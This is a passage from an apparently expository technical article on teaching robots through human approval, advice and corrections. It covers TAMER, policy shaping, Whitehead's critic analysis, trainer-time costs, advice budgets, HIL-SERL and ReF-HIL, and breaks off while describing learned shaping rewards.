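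The number $\beta$ sets how much influence the person has. In the 2010 experiment, several methods reduced this influence by 2 per cent after each attempt, which left about 13 per cent of it after 100 attempts. Action biasing and control sharing did best on both tasks. Reward shaping helped on Mountain Car but made no significant difference to pole balancing, even at its best setting. Knox and Stone conclude that approval helps most when it affects what the robot does and does not change its estimates of the task reward. Behboudian and colleagues later similarly kept advice out of the reward and added it only when choosing an action.

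Turning approval into a potential is safe in that the resulting reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it had the least effect of the eight methods Knox and Stone tested in 2010. They set each state's potential to the highest approval the model predicted there. They suggest that people's signals show which actions are better within a state but give little information about which states are better. If a trainer says "good" for the right action in every state, every state gets the same potential, and the shaping reward can't guide the robot toward better states.

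The robot's starting values also mattered. Sarsa alone did best when its values started too high, because each result that fell short of its estimate led it to try a different action. With advice, these results lowered the values of the recommended actions first, which made the other actions look better. Nearly all the methods worked better when the values started low. Most of the methods that beat Sarsa after 500 attempts with low starting values also beat it when it had 1,000.

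In these comparisons, the person had finished training before the robot began to learn from the task reward. The 2012 work also introduced a version that lets the person give feedback at any time. The person's influence grows in situations where they have recently given feedback, then slowly fades, so the robot returns to learning from the task reward if they leave.

### Policy shaping: approval as evidence

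In 2013, Griffith and colleagues proposed policy shaping, which also changes the choice of action directly. It treats each "good" or "bad" as evidence about whether an action is right, and allows for the person sometimes making mistakes. The designer doesn't have to give approval a size and balance it against the task reward.

Suppose a person gives the correct signal with probability $C$, and let $\Delta$ be the number of times they have called an action good minus the number of times they have called it bad. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is now

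$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

With $C = 0.8$, one "good" gives a probability of 0.8, and two give about 0.94. One "good" and one "bad" cancel out and give 0.5. If $C$ is 0.5, the person is guessing, and no number of presses changes the probability.

The robot multiplies these probabilities by those it has learned from the task reward, then rescales them so that they add up to 1. Suppose it can turn left or right, and the task reward favours right by 0.7 to 0.3, but one press gives left a probability of 0.8. The products are 0.24 for left and 0.14 for right, so the robot turns left with a probability of about 0.63. If later experience favours right by 0.95 to 0.05, the robot turns left with a probability of only about 0.17 after the same press. The person's influence fades as evidence from the task reward grows, without the designer having to schedule it.

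Policy shaping requires the designer to estimate how reliable the person is, and it assumes that the person's mistakes are independent. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that, like TAMER, it also assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the robot's current policy. If a person praises a detour twice while the robot is still bad and criticises it twice after the robot has improved, the signals cancel out, and the robot rates the detour as equally likely to be right or wrong, even though the person now wants something better.

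### Less grading, more correcting

Three recent robot systems avoid the problem by not asking people for approval during practice. In the HIL-SERL and Meituan systems, people correct the robot instead, and in *Robot Trains Robot*, a second robot gives the rewards. These examples are too few to establish a trend. Adding up rewards over time makes more sense when a machine supplies them, because it can apply the same standard all day without inflating rewards to encourage a struggling learner.

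## What does shaping cost the trainer?

Suppose a person teaches a robot to park at a charger by pressing "good" or "bad" twice per attempt. The robot needs 300 attempts of 20 seconds each, and after every attempt the person spends 30 seconds carrying it back to the start. At half a second each, the 600 presses take 5 minutes, while watching takes 100 minutes and carrying takes 150. A study that counted only the time spent pressing would leave out about 98 per cent of the person's time.

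The person also had to decide what to reward, learn to use the buttons well, and later correct any bad habits the robot had picked up. If the trainer is a program, its author does some of this work instead, and the tasks take a different amount of effort.

| Cost | A person training live | A program that a person wrote | When it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing stages and rewards | Light, since a rough plan will do | Heavy, since the author has to define progress exactly | Once per task, plus revisions |
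| Acquiring the skill | Practice at giving feedback | Programming, and knowing how the robot learns | Once per trainer |
| Watching the robot | Constant | Only for safety and faults | Every minute of learning |
| Giving signals | One judgement per signal | Almost nothing | Every signal |
| Resetting the scene | Manual work, unless the robot can reset itself | The same | Every attempt |
| Correcting mistakes | More signals, then another check | New code, then another training run | Whenever a mistake comes to light |

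A slow learner takes far more of a live trainer's time and effort than a fast one, but someone who writes a program to do the training may hardly notice the difference, as long as the robot can practise safely and reset itself.

Shaping takes the trainer time and effort even when there is no scene to reset. Knox and Stone instructed the people who trained their simulated hill-climbing car to drive it themselves first, until they had a clear idea of the fastest way up. They then trained a car for up to 20 attempts, sped it up, and watched 50 more to make sure it never got stuck. If it did, they had to slow it down, give negative feedback and watch another 50. Each person trained three cars. Someone who used all 20 attempts each time and never saw a car get stuck during the checks would watch 210 attempts, 150 of them only as a check.

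### Why a program usually judges every step

Touretzky and Saksida remarked that a person could not keep up with the reward schedules that Dorigo and Colombetti used, in which a program judged the robot's every move. Faster computers don't help. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) point out in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that a robot that acts ten times a second can't collect ten thousand samples any sooner by using a faster processor. Collecting them takes about 17 minutes. A program can judge all those moves as they happen, but a person who judged one every two seconds would need more than five and a half hours, and the robot would have to wait after each move.

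A live trainer can avoid this by giving fewer signals and letting the learning algorithm spread each one over several recent moves, but the trainer still has to watch every move. This is how one person could train a TurtleBot that made 30 decisions a second.

Writing a program to train the robot moves most of the human work from the training session to the design. Suppose the program takes 20 hours to write and test, while a live trainer needs one hour to prepare. If the robot can practise unattended, the program saves human time once the robot needs more than 19 hours of practice. The TurtleBot learned each behaviour in under two minutes, so writing a program would have wasted time. A live trainer would have been impractical for Asada's ball-shooting vehicle, which practised for the equivalent of about 43 hours before its third stage.

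The 20 hours are easy to underestimate, because the program has to recognise progress from whatever it can measure. When the robot's behaviour alone didn't show whether a move was right, Colombetti and Dorigo had the robot signal its internal state. They also tried teaching it to coordinate its behaviours in a simpler, unambiguous setting and then transferring what it had learned. If the robot has to shuttle between two lamps, for example, the designer could first place them on opposite sides of the robot, so that approaching one means leaving the other. The program then doesn't need access to the robot's memory, but someone has to devise the easier setting and check that what the robot learned there transfers.

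The trainer may also have to repeat the design work. Most of the experts Booth and colleagues surveyed had arrived at their latest reward by trial and error, and each revision takes another training run, which on a physical robot can mean another afternoon of resets.

### What judging each move buys

Whitehead (1991) calculated how much practice a robot can save if a critic tells it immediately whether each move was right. His proofs cover an idealised task in which moves never fail, the robot can reverse any move, and the only task reward comes at the goal.

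A Q-learning robot whose table starts at 0 wanders at random until it first reaches the goal. Let $p$ be the probability that a random move brings it one step closer, and $q$ the probability that it takes it one step farther away. If $h_j$ is the average number of moves it needs to get from distance $j$ to distance $j-1$, then

$$h_j = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{q}{p}\,h_{j+1}, \qquad h_k = \frac{1}{p},$$

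where $k$ is the farthest the robot can be from the goal. Adding up $h_1$ to $h_i$ gives the average time to the first success from distance $i$. When $q$ is larger than $p$, each extra step of distance multiplies the largest term by $q/p$, so the total grows exponentially with $k$.

Even a slight tendency to drift away from the goal can greatly increase the number of moves a robot needs to reach it. Suppose each move takes the robot one step toward the goal with probability $p = 0.45$ and one step away with probability $q = 0.55$. Starting ten steps from the goal, the robot needs about 2,500 moves on average if it can never be more than 20 steps away, and about 1.1 million if it can stray as far as 50 steps.

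Now suppose a critic judges every move correctly and the robot immediately reverses each wrong one. It needs at most $1/p$ tries on average to find the right move at each distance. A wrong try costs two moves and the right one costs one, so the average total is at most

$$\left(\frac{2}{p} - 1\right) i,$$

or about 34 moves in the example, however far the robot could have strayed.

The robot must be able to go back, because a judgement arrives after it has left the state the judgement applies to. A robot that can't reverse its moves can give up after a bad one and start again, which Whitehead showed also keeps the search short. Restarting takes no effort in a simulator, but someone may have to carry a real robot back after every mistake, so less practice for the robot can mean more work resetting it.

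Whitehead also considered a critic who comments only occasionally, with a robot that has no quick way back. The guaranteed limit on search time is then inversely proportional to the probability of a comment on each move. It still grows only in proportion to the robot's greatest distance from the goal, so even rare feedback avoids exponential search. But if the critic comments on one move in ten instead of every move, the limit rises tenfold. Within that limit, the critic makes the same number of comments but spends ten times as long watching, a difference that counting comments alone would miss.

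Whitehead's critic always knows the best move, but most trainers don't. Caironi and Dorigo considered trainers who are sometimes wrong. They hypothesized that Q-learning converges much faster when a trainer can judge whether each action sets the robot up to reach its goal. They tested this in a grid world where a simple simulated robot had to reach a target. The robot received a delayed reward at the target and immediate rewards from the trainer. They compared ordinary Q-learning, two of Whitehead's critic algorithms, and two of their own, TL and MTL, which can use immediate rewards even when these are locally wrong and misleading.

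A program that rewards every move toward the target, for example, gives the wrong signal wherever a wall forces a detour. In the algorithm Whitehead analysed, the robot keeps a running average of the critic's signals for each action and adds it to the action's Q-value when it chooses. Suppose the detour takes five steps, the target is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The first step of the detour is then worth about 0.66. Driving into the wall is worth about 0.59, since it only delays the detour by a step. If the critic's signals are 0.04 for driving at the wall and −0.04 for turning away, they outweigh this difference in value, and the robot will keep hitting the wall as long as the signals continue.

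A learner that can overcome such errors saves design work, because the author of the program no longer has to anticipate every wall. In practice this may matter more than the faster learning. A grid world can show how much practice the robot saves, but the hours the author saves would have to be measured separately.

### Getting people to train for longer

In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues measured what live trainers did. They asked people to train a Tetris-playing program using TAMER, which learns to predict a person's approval, and let them train as often as they liked for seven days. Of the 70 people who signed up, 19 never started or used the wrong ID when they returned, leaving 51.

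Sixteen trainers saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar for each game showing how many lines the program had cleared. The remaining 19 saw a bar for each piece showing how uncertain the program was about where to put it. Li and colleagues hoped both displays would keep trainers interested, and that the uncertainty display would also direct their feedback to where the program most needed it.

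The displays did keep people training. Li, Hung and colleagues, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, an earlier account of the same study, give the increases as percentages, which convert to these multiples:

| | Game only | Performance shown | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Time spent training | 1 | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
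| Pieces placed during training | 1 | 6.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Button presses | 1 | 2.7 times | 4.9 times |
| Lines cleared per game afterwards | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

The people who saw the program's uncertainty pressed buttons the most, but those who saw its performance spent the most time, so which group worked hardest depends on the measure. The times may not include silent watching after a trainer's last feedback, because the software ended a session when feedback stopped.

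The extra work produced no statistically significant difference in lines cleared, so the study doesn't show that either display changed how well the programs played. Nearly all the improvement came within the first 600 pieces, but the longest training run went on for about 20,000, so most of the effort in long runs went into programs that had stopped improving.

The uncertainty display may even have done harm, possibly because feedback lowered the uncertainty whether or not the trainer's judgement was right. The program compared the current board with the three most similar boards that had already received feedback, and took a weighted average of the differences, with weights of 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15. Differences of 10, 20 and 40, for example, give an uncertainty of 17.5. Once the trainer presses either button, the current board counts as its own closest match, so the differences become 0, 10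 and 20, and the uncertainty falls to 6.

Li and colleagues suspected that people had begun pressing buttons just to lower the uncertainty bar. They tested this by taking feedback from people who had seen only the game and adding random signals to a quarter of the moves that had received none. Programs trained on the altered feedback were about as uncertain and played about as badly as those whose trainers had seen the bar. Random pressing could therefore explain the result, but the test doesn't show that people did it. Li and colleagues relate the finding to the management saying "you get what you measure".

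### Feedback fades

People give a lot of feedback early in training and very little later, according to earlier research summarised in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*. In the Tetris study, everyone who saw only the game had stopped giving feedback by the time the program had placed 2,800 pieces. The other two groups also gave fewer signals over time, with the slowest decline among people who could see the program's uncertainty.

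Some of this decline is harmless, since a robot that has learned the task needs less correction. Knox and Stone told some of their Tetris trainers to speed up the game and stop giving feedback if the program became too good and they got bored. But boredom can also lower a trainer's standards. Knox and colleagues observe that trainers usually accept a range of policies as good enough, and that the range may widen when they lose interest. Counting signals therefore doesn't show whether a trainer gave less feedback out of satisfaction or boredom.

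Researchers have tried several ways to keep feedback coming. In an experiment by Knox and others that Li and colleagues describe, the program chose moves it rated lower whenever feedback became sparse. People responded with more feedback, but the program performed worse than one that always chose the move it rated highest. Competition worked better. *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2017), a study with 85 participants, found that a leaderboard increased people's engagement and improved the programs they trained. Messages telling trainers how their program compared with others led more people to train for longer and improved learning further. Knox and Stone had offered a prize, a choice of vodka or dinner, to whoever trained the best Tetris player.

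A competition makes training more appealing but doesn't reduce the work, and someone training a household robot has no leaderboard. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, examines whether a program could learn from the trainer's facial expressions. That might spare the trainer from pressing a button, but they would still have to watch.

### Mental workload and skill

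Knox and colleagues argued in 2009 that judging a robot probably takes less mental effort than driving it by remote control, but did not measure the effort of either. More recent robot studies often use the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate a task's mental demands, physical demands and time pressure, as well as their own effort, frustration and performance.

A study can detect only the burdens its questions cover. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of people teaching household robots about particular objects, adds questions about the burden of monitoring what the robot still doesn't know and of being interrupted. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) uses a shorter version of the questionnaire to compare guiding a robot by hand, by joystick and by gesture, and combines five ratings into one score. The combined score is convenient but can hide important differences. A method rated 6 out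 of 7 for mental demand and 2 for physical demand gets the same total as one with those two ratings reversed, although a tired person and a person with a weak arm would choose differently.

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tested ways for people with paralysis to tell an assistive robot how they wanted it to behave. Participants watched recordings of the robot and then answered a questionnaire, compared pairs of settings, or commented in their own words. Free comments were less demanding than exhaustive pairwise comparisons on every part of the NASA-TLX. The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words, so counting signals is a poor way to measure effort. But because participants watched recordings, they didn't have to respond in time to a moving robot or put anything back in place.

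Time is easier to compare across methods than the number of signals. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) measures the total time from the start of training until a person has given ten successful demonstrations, and also counts failed attempts. A study of evaluative feedback could similarly measure the time from the first instruction to the last check, including pauses and resets. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes the number of signals, the time spent on each request for feedback, and cognitive load. It also aims to compare people's effort when the robot asks for feedback with their effort when they decide when to give it. Requests at a fixed rate would keep people giving feedback, but could interrupt them when they have nothing to say, and the Tetris study suggests that feedback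 given only to satisfy the program may be worthless.

People don't need to be experts to give feedback that a program can learn from. In *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, Li, Hung and Whiteson had 209 adults and 352 children train a program at a science museum in Amsterdam, and found that TAMER could learn the video game *Infinite Mario* from either group. Giving good feedback is harder, as the wide gap between the best and worst trainers of the hill-climbing car suggests. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) therefore treats it as a skill to teach. Novices set a reward with a red slider while a blue one shows the ideal value, and the exercises become harder as they learn. Someone must already know the ideal reward for the practice task, so the lessons are useful only if people can apply them to tasks where nobody has worked out the ideal reward.

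## When does occasional instruction cost less than shaping?

A trainer who shapes a robot live has to watch it for the whole session. The trainer could instead let the robot practise alone and give occasional instructions, telling or showing it what to do by naming an action, demonstrating the task or taking over the controls. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020), a survey of such methods, sorts a trainer's signals by when they apply. Guidance concerns the robot's next action, while feedback concerns one it has already taken. Feedback can also be corrective, as when a trainer says "you should have turned left" instead of just "bad".

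One instruction can replace several judgements. If a robot has four possible actions and only one is right, a trainer can name it with one signal. If the trainer can only say "good" or "bad", the robot needs 2.5 tries on average to find the right action, even if it never repeats a mistake. With 20 possible actions, it needs 10.5.

The saving is larger when the reward comes late. A robot choosing at random completes the ten-step task about once in a million attempts. If a trainer names all ten actions, the robot succeeds on its first attempt. Q-learning then stores a value only for the last step, so the trainer has to name nine actions on the second attempt, eight on the third, and so on. After ten attempts and 55 instructions, the robot can complete the task alone. A learner that passes credit back to many earlier steps at once might need only the first ten instructions.

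These are minimum figures for a robot that never forgets and a trainer who is never wrong, and they leave out the time the trainer spends watching between instructions.

### A hint when learning stalls

Clouse and Utgoff proposed an early method of occasional instruction in *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (1992). According to Baroglio, in *Exploiting Qualitative Knowledge to Enhance Skill Acquisition*, a human trainer watches the robot learn from rewards and steps in only when it gets stuck. The trainer suggests an action, the robot carries it out, and learning continues.

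Sheppard and Salzberg, in *Bootstrapping Memory-Based Learning with Genetic Algorithms*, add some detail about the learner. It consists of two small networks, one of which supplies reinforcement to the other. Each keeps eligibility traces, a fading record of recent choices that determines how much credit or blame each choice gets from the next reward. Put together, the two accounts give this procedure:

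1. The robot practises alone while the trainer monitors its overall progress.
2. If its performance stops improving, the method resets the eligibility traces in both networks.
3. The trainer supplies actions, and the robot carries them out.
4. The robot goes back to choosing its own actions and learning from the rewards.

The reset prevents the moves that got the robot stuck from getting credit for the trainer's actions. Suppose a robot has been circling in a corner, the trainer then directs it to the goal in five actions, and each trace shrinks by a fifth at every step. Without a reset, the last circling move would get about 33 per cent ($0.8^5$) of the credit that the final move to the goal gets, instead of none.

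This trainer gives few signals but still has to notice when learning stalls. A program could track the robot's score and alert the trainer, though it would need scores from enough attempts to distinguish a real stall from a run of bad luck. Baroglio raises the harder problem that in many tasks the robot has to respond to forces and speeds that change too quickly for a person to follow.

Hints don't have to be exact, however. *Introducing interactive help for reinforcement learners*, by Montagne, Preux and Delepoulle, used four straight lines to show where the car might go in the Mountain Car task. The lines didn't follow the curve of the road or indicate speed, and none showed the rocking motion that gets the car up the hill. The program made moves along these lines look more valuable at first, then reduced the lines' influence.

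Every combination of lines that the researchers tried sped up learning. Even the two that went up and down the hill opposite the goal helped, presumably because the car has to back up that hill to gain speed. The lines helped most when their influence stayed constant during an attempt and shrank from one attempt to the next. A trainer can therefore give useful instructions without knowing how to do the whole task, at least when the task is easy to draw.

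### Spending a limited amount of advice

*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) tested when a trainer should give instructions if it can give only a fixed number. Both trainer and learner were programs, and the trainer had already mastered the task by reinforcement learning. It could see what the learner did, but not the learner's internal workings, and could tell it the right action. The limit was 1,000 pieces of advice in the video game *Pac-Man*, about half the number of moves in one well-played game, and 100 in Mountain Car.

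They compared four rules for spending the budget:

| Rule | When the trainer gives advice | What the trainer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Early advising | In the first states the learner reaches | Watch until the budget runs out |
| Importance advising | In states where the choice matters a lot | Rate every state |
| Mistake correcting | In important states, when the learner announces a wrong action | Rate every state and check every announcement |
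| Predictive advising | In important states, when the trainer expects a wrong action | Rate every state and predict every action |

The trainer rates a state's importance from its own learned values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If a ghost is close, for example, the best move might be worth 900 points and the worst 50, so the importance is 850. In an empty corridor, the moves might range from 880 to 900 points, so the importance is 20.

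The formula can still lead the trainer to waste advice. If three moves are worth 900, 895 and 50, the state counts as important even when the learner is only choosing between the first two. Under mistake correcting, the trainer would then use up a piece of advice to gain five points if the learner chose the second move.

Torrey and Taylor tried the rules on two kinds of *Pac-Man* learner. One used 16 simple features and levelled off at about 2,600 points, while the other used 7 carefully engineered features and reached about 3,800. With a trainer of the same kind, the 16-feature learner benefited a lot even from early advising. For the 7-feature learner, early advising made no significant difference, importance advising helped, predictive advising helped more, and mistake correcting helped most. In Mountain Car, importance advising and mistake correcting tended to have small advantages.

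Predictive advising depends on how well the trainer predicts the learner's next move. In *Pac-Man*, the trainer was right 79 to 86 per cent of the time when the trainer and learner used the same features. When a 7-feature trainer taught a 16-feature learner, accuracy fell to 61 per cent, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising. In Mountain Car, the trainer was right only about half the time.

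A trainer can also help a learner that will eventually surpass it. When the 16-feature trainers corrected actual or predicted mistakes, the 7-feature learners learned faster, and they later scored higher than their trainers.

Mistake correcting makes the best use of advice, but it could take a human trainer the most time. When a 7-feature trainer taught a 7-feature learner, it did best to spread importance advising over 20 games, predictive advising over 60 and mistake correcting over 100. A game can last 2,000 moves, so a trainer correcting mistakes might check up to 200,000 moves to give 1,000 pieces of advice. A program can do that easily, but a person checking one move a second would need about 55 hours. With early advising, the trainer gives all its advice within the first game or so and can then leave.

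Torrey and Taylor also tried ten thresholds of importance for each trainer and reported the one that worked best. Someone teaching a single robot would have to guess the threshold.

A program that does a task well may not be the best one to teach it. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, trained simulated robots to clean a table using either a shorter or a longer sequence of actions. Robots that specialised in the shorter sequence earned the most reward but never visited some states. Cruz and colleagues then used trained robots to advise new ones, with a 25 per cent chance of advice at any point. Learners did better with a trainer that had practised both sequences, probably because beginners wander into states that a specialist has never visited. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, similarly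 found in *Pac-Man* that choosing a good trainer depends on how much its scores vary relative to their average, as well as on the average itself.

### Who notices that the robot needs help?

Clouse later worked on a learner that asks for advice whenever its confidence in a state is low. According to Torrey and Taylor, Clouse measured confidence with the same formula they use for importance, but applied it to the values the learner had estimated so far. If a robot's values for three actions are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, the gap between the highest and lowest is only 0.02, so it asks for help. If the values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, it acts alone.

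A robot that follows this rule may keep asking in a state where all the actions are equally good, so the answer doesn't help. It will also fail to ask when it strongly favours the wrong action, so a person still has to watch if that action could damage something.

How much of the trainer's time occasional instruction takes depends largely on whether the trainer has to watch the robot practise. In an invented example, a person can train a robot by continuous shaping in three hours. With occasional instruction, the robot needs five hours because it practises mostly alone, and the person gives it fifty instructions of 40 seconds each. The instructions take about 33 minutes in total, but the trainer would spend the full five hours if they had to watch the robot throughout.

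| Method (invented figures) | Robot's training time | Trainer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous shaping | 3 hours | 180 minutes |
| Instruction when the robot calls for help | 5 hours | About 33 minutes |
| Instruction by a trainer who watches throughout | 5 hours | 300 minutes |

The robot gets the same fifty instructions in the last two cases, but a trainer who has to watch it spends nine times as long. For that trainer, instruction saves time only if it trains the robot in under three hours. The 33-minute estimate also depends on the robot being able to reset itself, so that nobody has to stay with it between calls.

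Even when the robot does call, each call takes more than 40 seconds of the trainer's time. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) notes that an intervention interrupts the person's other work, adds a delay every time control changes hands, and takes time itself. If walking over and working out what went wrong adds a minute per call, the fifty calls take 83 minutes. Each call would have to take almost three extra minutes before shaping took less of the trainer's time.

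A designer can therefore save the trainer time by having the robot make fewer, longer calls. Twenty calls of 100 seconds contain as much instruction as fifty calls of 40 seconds. With an extra minute per call, the twenty calls take 53 minutes in total, while the fifty take 83.

LazyDAgger is a form of imitation learning, in which a robot learns to copy a supervisor who takes control at times. It extends an earlier method, SafeDAgger, to reduce the number of times control switches between the robot and the supervisor. In simulations of three control tasks, LazyDAgger needed 60 per cent fewer switches on average than SafeDAgger and performed as well as the best existing methods. On a physical two-armed robot handling fabric, it also needed 60 per cent fewer switches, and the trained robot's success rate was 60 per cent higher.

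One general way to avoid rapid switching is to use two thresholds. A robot might call for help when it estimates a 30 per cent risk of error, but take back control only when the risk falls below 10 per cent. With a single threshold, a robot whose estimate hovered around 30 per cent would keep calling the trainer back. But with two, the trainer sometimes guides the robot through moves it could have made alone.

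### Taking over a real arm

A person can take over a physical arm with a hand controller instead of naming actions, which avoids Baroglio's problem of moves that come too quickly to name. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a system that works this way, HIL-SERL, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. They used it to train robots with one or two arms to flip an object in a pan, knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, fit a timing belt, and assemble parts of a computer, a car dashboard and an IKEA shelf.

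A person first gives the robot 20 to 30 demonstrations. The researchers also train a program to recognise success from example images. The robot gets a reward only when it completes the task. While it practises, the person can take over at any moment with a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers the arm in all directions, and then hand back control. At each update, the learning program draws half its data from the demonstrations and half from practice, so the small set of demonstrations keeps its influence as hours of practice accumulate.

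After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the HIL-SERL robots succeeded nearly every time on almost all the tasks. Robots trained by imitation learning on the same amount of human data succeeded about half as often on average and took 1.8 times as long per attempt. On most tasks, the HIL-SERL robots were faster than people. A trainer's instructions don't have to be the best possible, because the robot can use the task reward to improve on them.

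Luo and colleagues considered shaping rewards but found that they take a long time to design, have to be redesigned for each task, and aren't feasible for some complex ones. They found people's corrections crucial, especially on tasks that are hard to learn from scratch. Their approach also takes design work. Each task needs demonstrations and a program that recognises success, and the arm needs a low-level controller that keeps random movements safe.

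With HIL-SERL, the trainer has to watch throughout to know when to take over, so training takes 1 to 2.5 hours of the person's attention, plus the time for the demonstrations. In the invented example, this would be the case where the trainer watches throughout, but with a much shorter session because the robot learns faster. As the robot improves, the person takes over less often but has to pay just as much attention, so the trainer's effort can fall less than the intervention rate does.

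Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University have since shortened the sessions further. In *ReF-HIL*, they tested their system on five tasks with a physical arm, including unscrewing a bottle cap, fitting a gear and inserting a plug. A person gave 20 demonstrations per task and then corrected the robot as it practised. The robot reached a 90 per cent success rate after 18 to 63 minutes of active training and finished at 91.7 to 100 per cent. Overall, it learned more efficiently than with HIL-SERL or two other methods.

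ReF-HIL gets more information from each intervention than HIL-SERL does. When a person takes over, they show the robot what to do and also imply that it was doing something wrong. HIL-SERL stores the person's actions but doesn't explicitly use that judgement. ReF-HIL lowers the value of up to ten of the robot's own moves from the second before the intervention (the arm receives ten commands a second). Their average value has to fall below that of the action the robot has learned from people's successes, by at least the penalty for one step. If that action has a value of 2 and the penalty is 0.05, the average has to fall to 1.95 or below.

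The person can also mark a state as unrecoverable. The program then values that state as if every remaining step would be penalized and no success would follow. This mark is evaluative feedback, so ReF-HIL combines instruction with some of the judging that shaping relies on.

Many systems that learn from people penalise any departure from what the person did. This helps early in training but can later prevent the robot from finding something better. ReF-HIL learns which actions are close to those people have used in similar situations. The robot can choose the action within that range that it expects to earn the most reward, and the program pulls it back if it strays outside. If people lower a plug at 1 to 3 centimetres a second, for instance, the robot might settle on the speed that works best within roughly that range. The trainer's habits still limit what the robot can learn, because it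 would be unlikely to discover a completely different way of inserting the plug.

### Instructions whose meaning the robot has to learn

In the examples so far, somebody programmed the meaning of each word, gesture or button beforehand. This also takes work, and someone who can't program can't add new signals. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020), the robot learned what a person's gestures meant while it learned the task.

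Suppose a robot has to sort 20 kinds of object into four bins and finds out after each try whether it chose correctly. It may make three wrong tries for each kind, or 60 in all. If a person instead makes one of four gestures for each object, one gesture per bin, and the robot doesn't know what the gestures mean, it needs at most three wrong tries to learn each gesture, or 12 in all. Once it has learned that a wave means the second bin, it can sort every object for which the person waves.

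Najar and colleagues' method learns what instructions mean from the robot's ordinary learning signal, which measures how much better or worse a step turned out than predicted. The signal can come from a task reward, a person's evaluative feedback or both. Some earlier methods could learn the meaning of an instruction only if the person gave one at every step. This method lets the trainer skip steps, so it suits someone who helps only occasionally.

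In simulated sorting and maze tasks, and on a real robot, the method sped up learning and reduced the number of teaching signals people had to give. The robot still has to recognise each gesture and identify it as an instruction. A trainer who uses the same gesture for two different actions could mislead the robot in many states at once, so Najar and colleagues tested in simulation how well the method works when signals are missing or mistaken.

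### Comparing feedback with demonstration

None of the experiments described so far compares instruction with live shaping for the same amount of trainer time. Torrey and Taylor allowed each trainer the same number of instructions, and the HIL-SERL team compared their robots with imitation learners that had the same amount of human data. The closest comparison is a pilot study by Knox, Taylor and Stone in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*. They knew of no earlier research that focused on comparing ways of teaching reinforcement learners.

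Sixteen students in a first computer science course trained programs to balance a pole and to drive the car up the hill. Each student taught both by demonstration and by feedback through TAMER, the system that predicts a person's approval. The programs performed better with demonstration than with feedback, both during teaching and afterwards.

This result is weak evidence for demonstration in general. Most of the students used feedback first, 14 of 16 in the pole task and 9 of 13 in the hill task. When used second, the two methods produced almost the same results. The researchers also changed their instructions partway through, telling students to give feedback more often, and the feedback-trained programs improved. In an earlier experiment with better-prepared trainers, feedback scores had been much closer to demonstration scores. Knox and colleagues didn't test for statistical significance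 because the sample was too small.

The study also compared the methods after equal numbers of attempts, although attempts varied in length. A balancing attempt lasts as long as the pole stays up, so the demonstrators, who kept it up longer, spent more time per attempt. On the hill, an attempt ends when the car reaches the goal, so the students who gave feedback spent more time per attempt. A fair test would give every trainer the same number of minutes and then compare the finished policies.

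### When the trainer can judge but not perform

Knox and colleagues expected feedback to have several advantages over demonstration, though they didn't test most of them. A trainer can use the same "good" and "bad" buttons for every task, while a demonstrator needs controls suited to the task. The trainer also sees what the robot has learned so far, whereas a demonstrator usually sees only their own performance.

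The strongest argument for feedback is that some robots are too complicated for a person to control. HIL-SERL makes this less of a problem for arms, because the person steers only the gripper while software moves the joints. But a person can't place a walking robot's legs several times a second. They can still see that it is limping and say whether one stretch of walking was better than another, so feedback is more practical for these robots.

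Knox and colleagues also expected that judging might take less expertise than demonstrating. After the pilot, they tentatively concluded that people should be able to do a new task themselves, or have seen it done well, before training a robot by feedback. Little skill may be enough, though, since most Deep TAMER trainers produced a program that bowled better than they did.

A trainer who can describe success but can't produce it may still be able to use instruction with a program's help. In Baroglio's method, a person writes what the robot should achieve, such as keeping the pole upright, without saying how. At each step, a program makes random changes to the robot's planned action sequence, predicts where each version would lead, and scores the results against the description. The robot carries out the best version and learns from it as it would from a trainer's instruction.

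In simulation, the robot typically first balanced the pole after about 300 attempts. When the program also applied each lesson to the mirror-image situation, with the pole leaning the other way, it took 20 to 40. Nobody had to demonstrate anything or watch the robot practise. But Baroglio gave the program a perfect model of the cart and pole, which a designer rarely has for a real robot.

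## Can the robot or another machine do the shaping?

Baroglio's program worked out its own instructions, but it could score them only after a person had described success for each task. A robot with a hand-made shaping reward also needs a person to define progress in each new place. Konidaris and Barto objected to this loss of autonomy and proposed in 2005 that a robot facing many similar tasks should learn its own shaping reward from the easy ones.

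### Learning a shaping reward from easier tasks

Their example is a robot that has to find a source of heat in one building after another. It needs a map to tell places apart, and what it learns about one building's map is useless in the next. But a reading on its temperature gauge means the same thing everywhere. Konidaris and Barto therefore give the robot two descriptions of its situation. The "problem-space" description identifies the state within the current task, and the "agent-space" description consists of sensations that keep their meaning from task to task. The method has four steps:

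1. The robot solves a small task by ordinary reinforcement learning and stores a value for each state.
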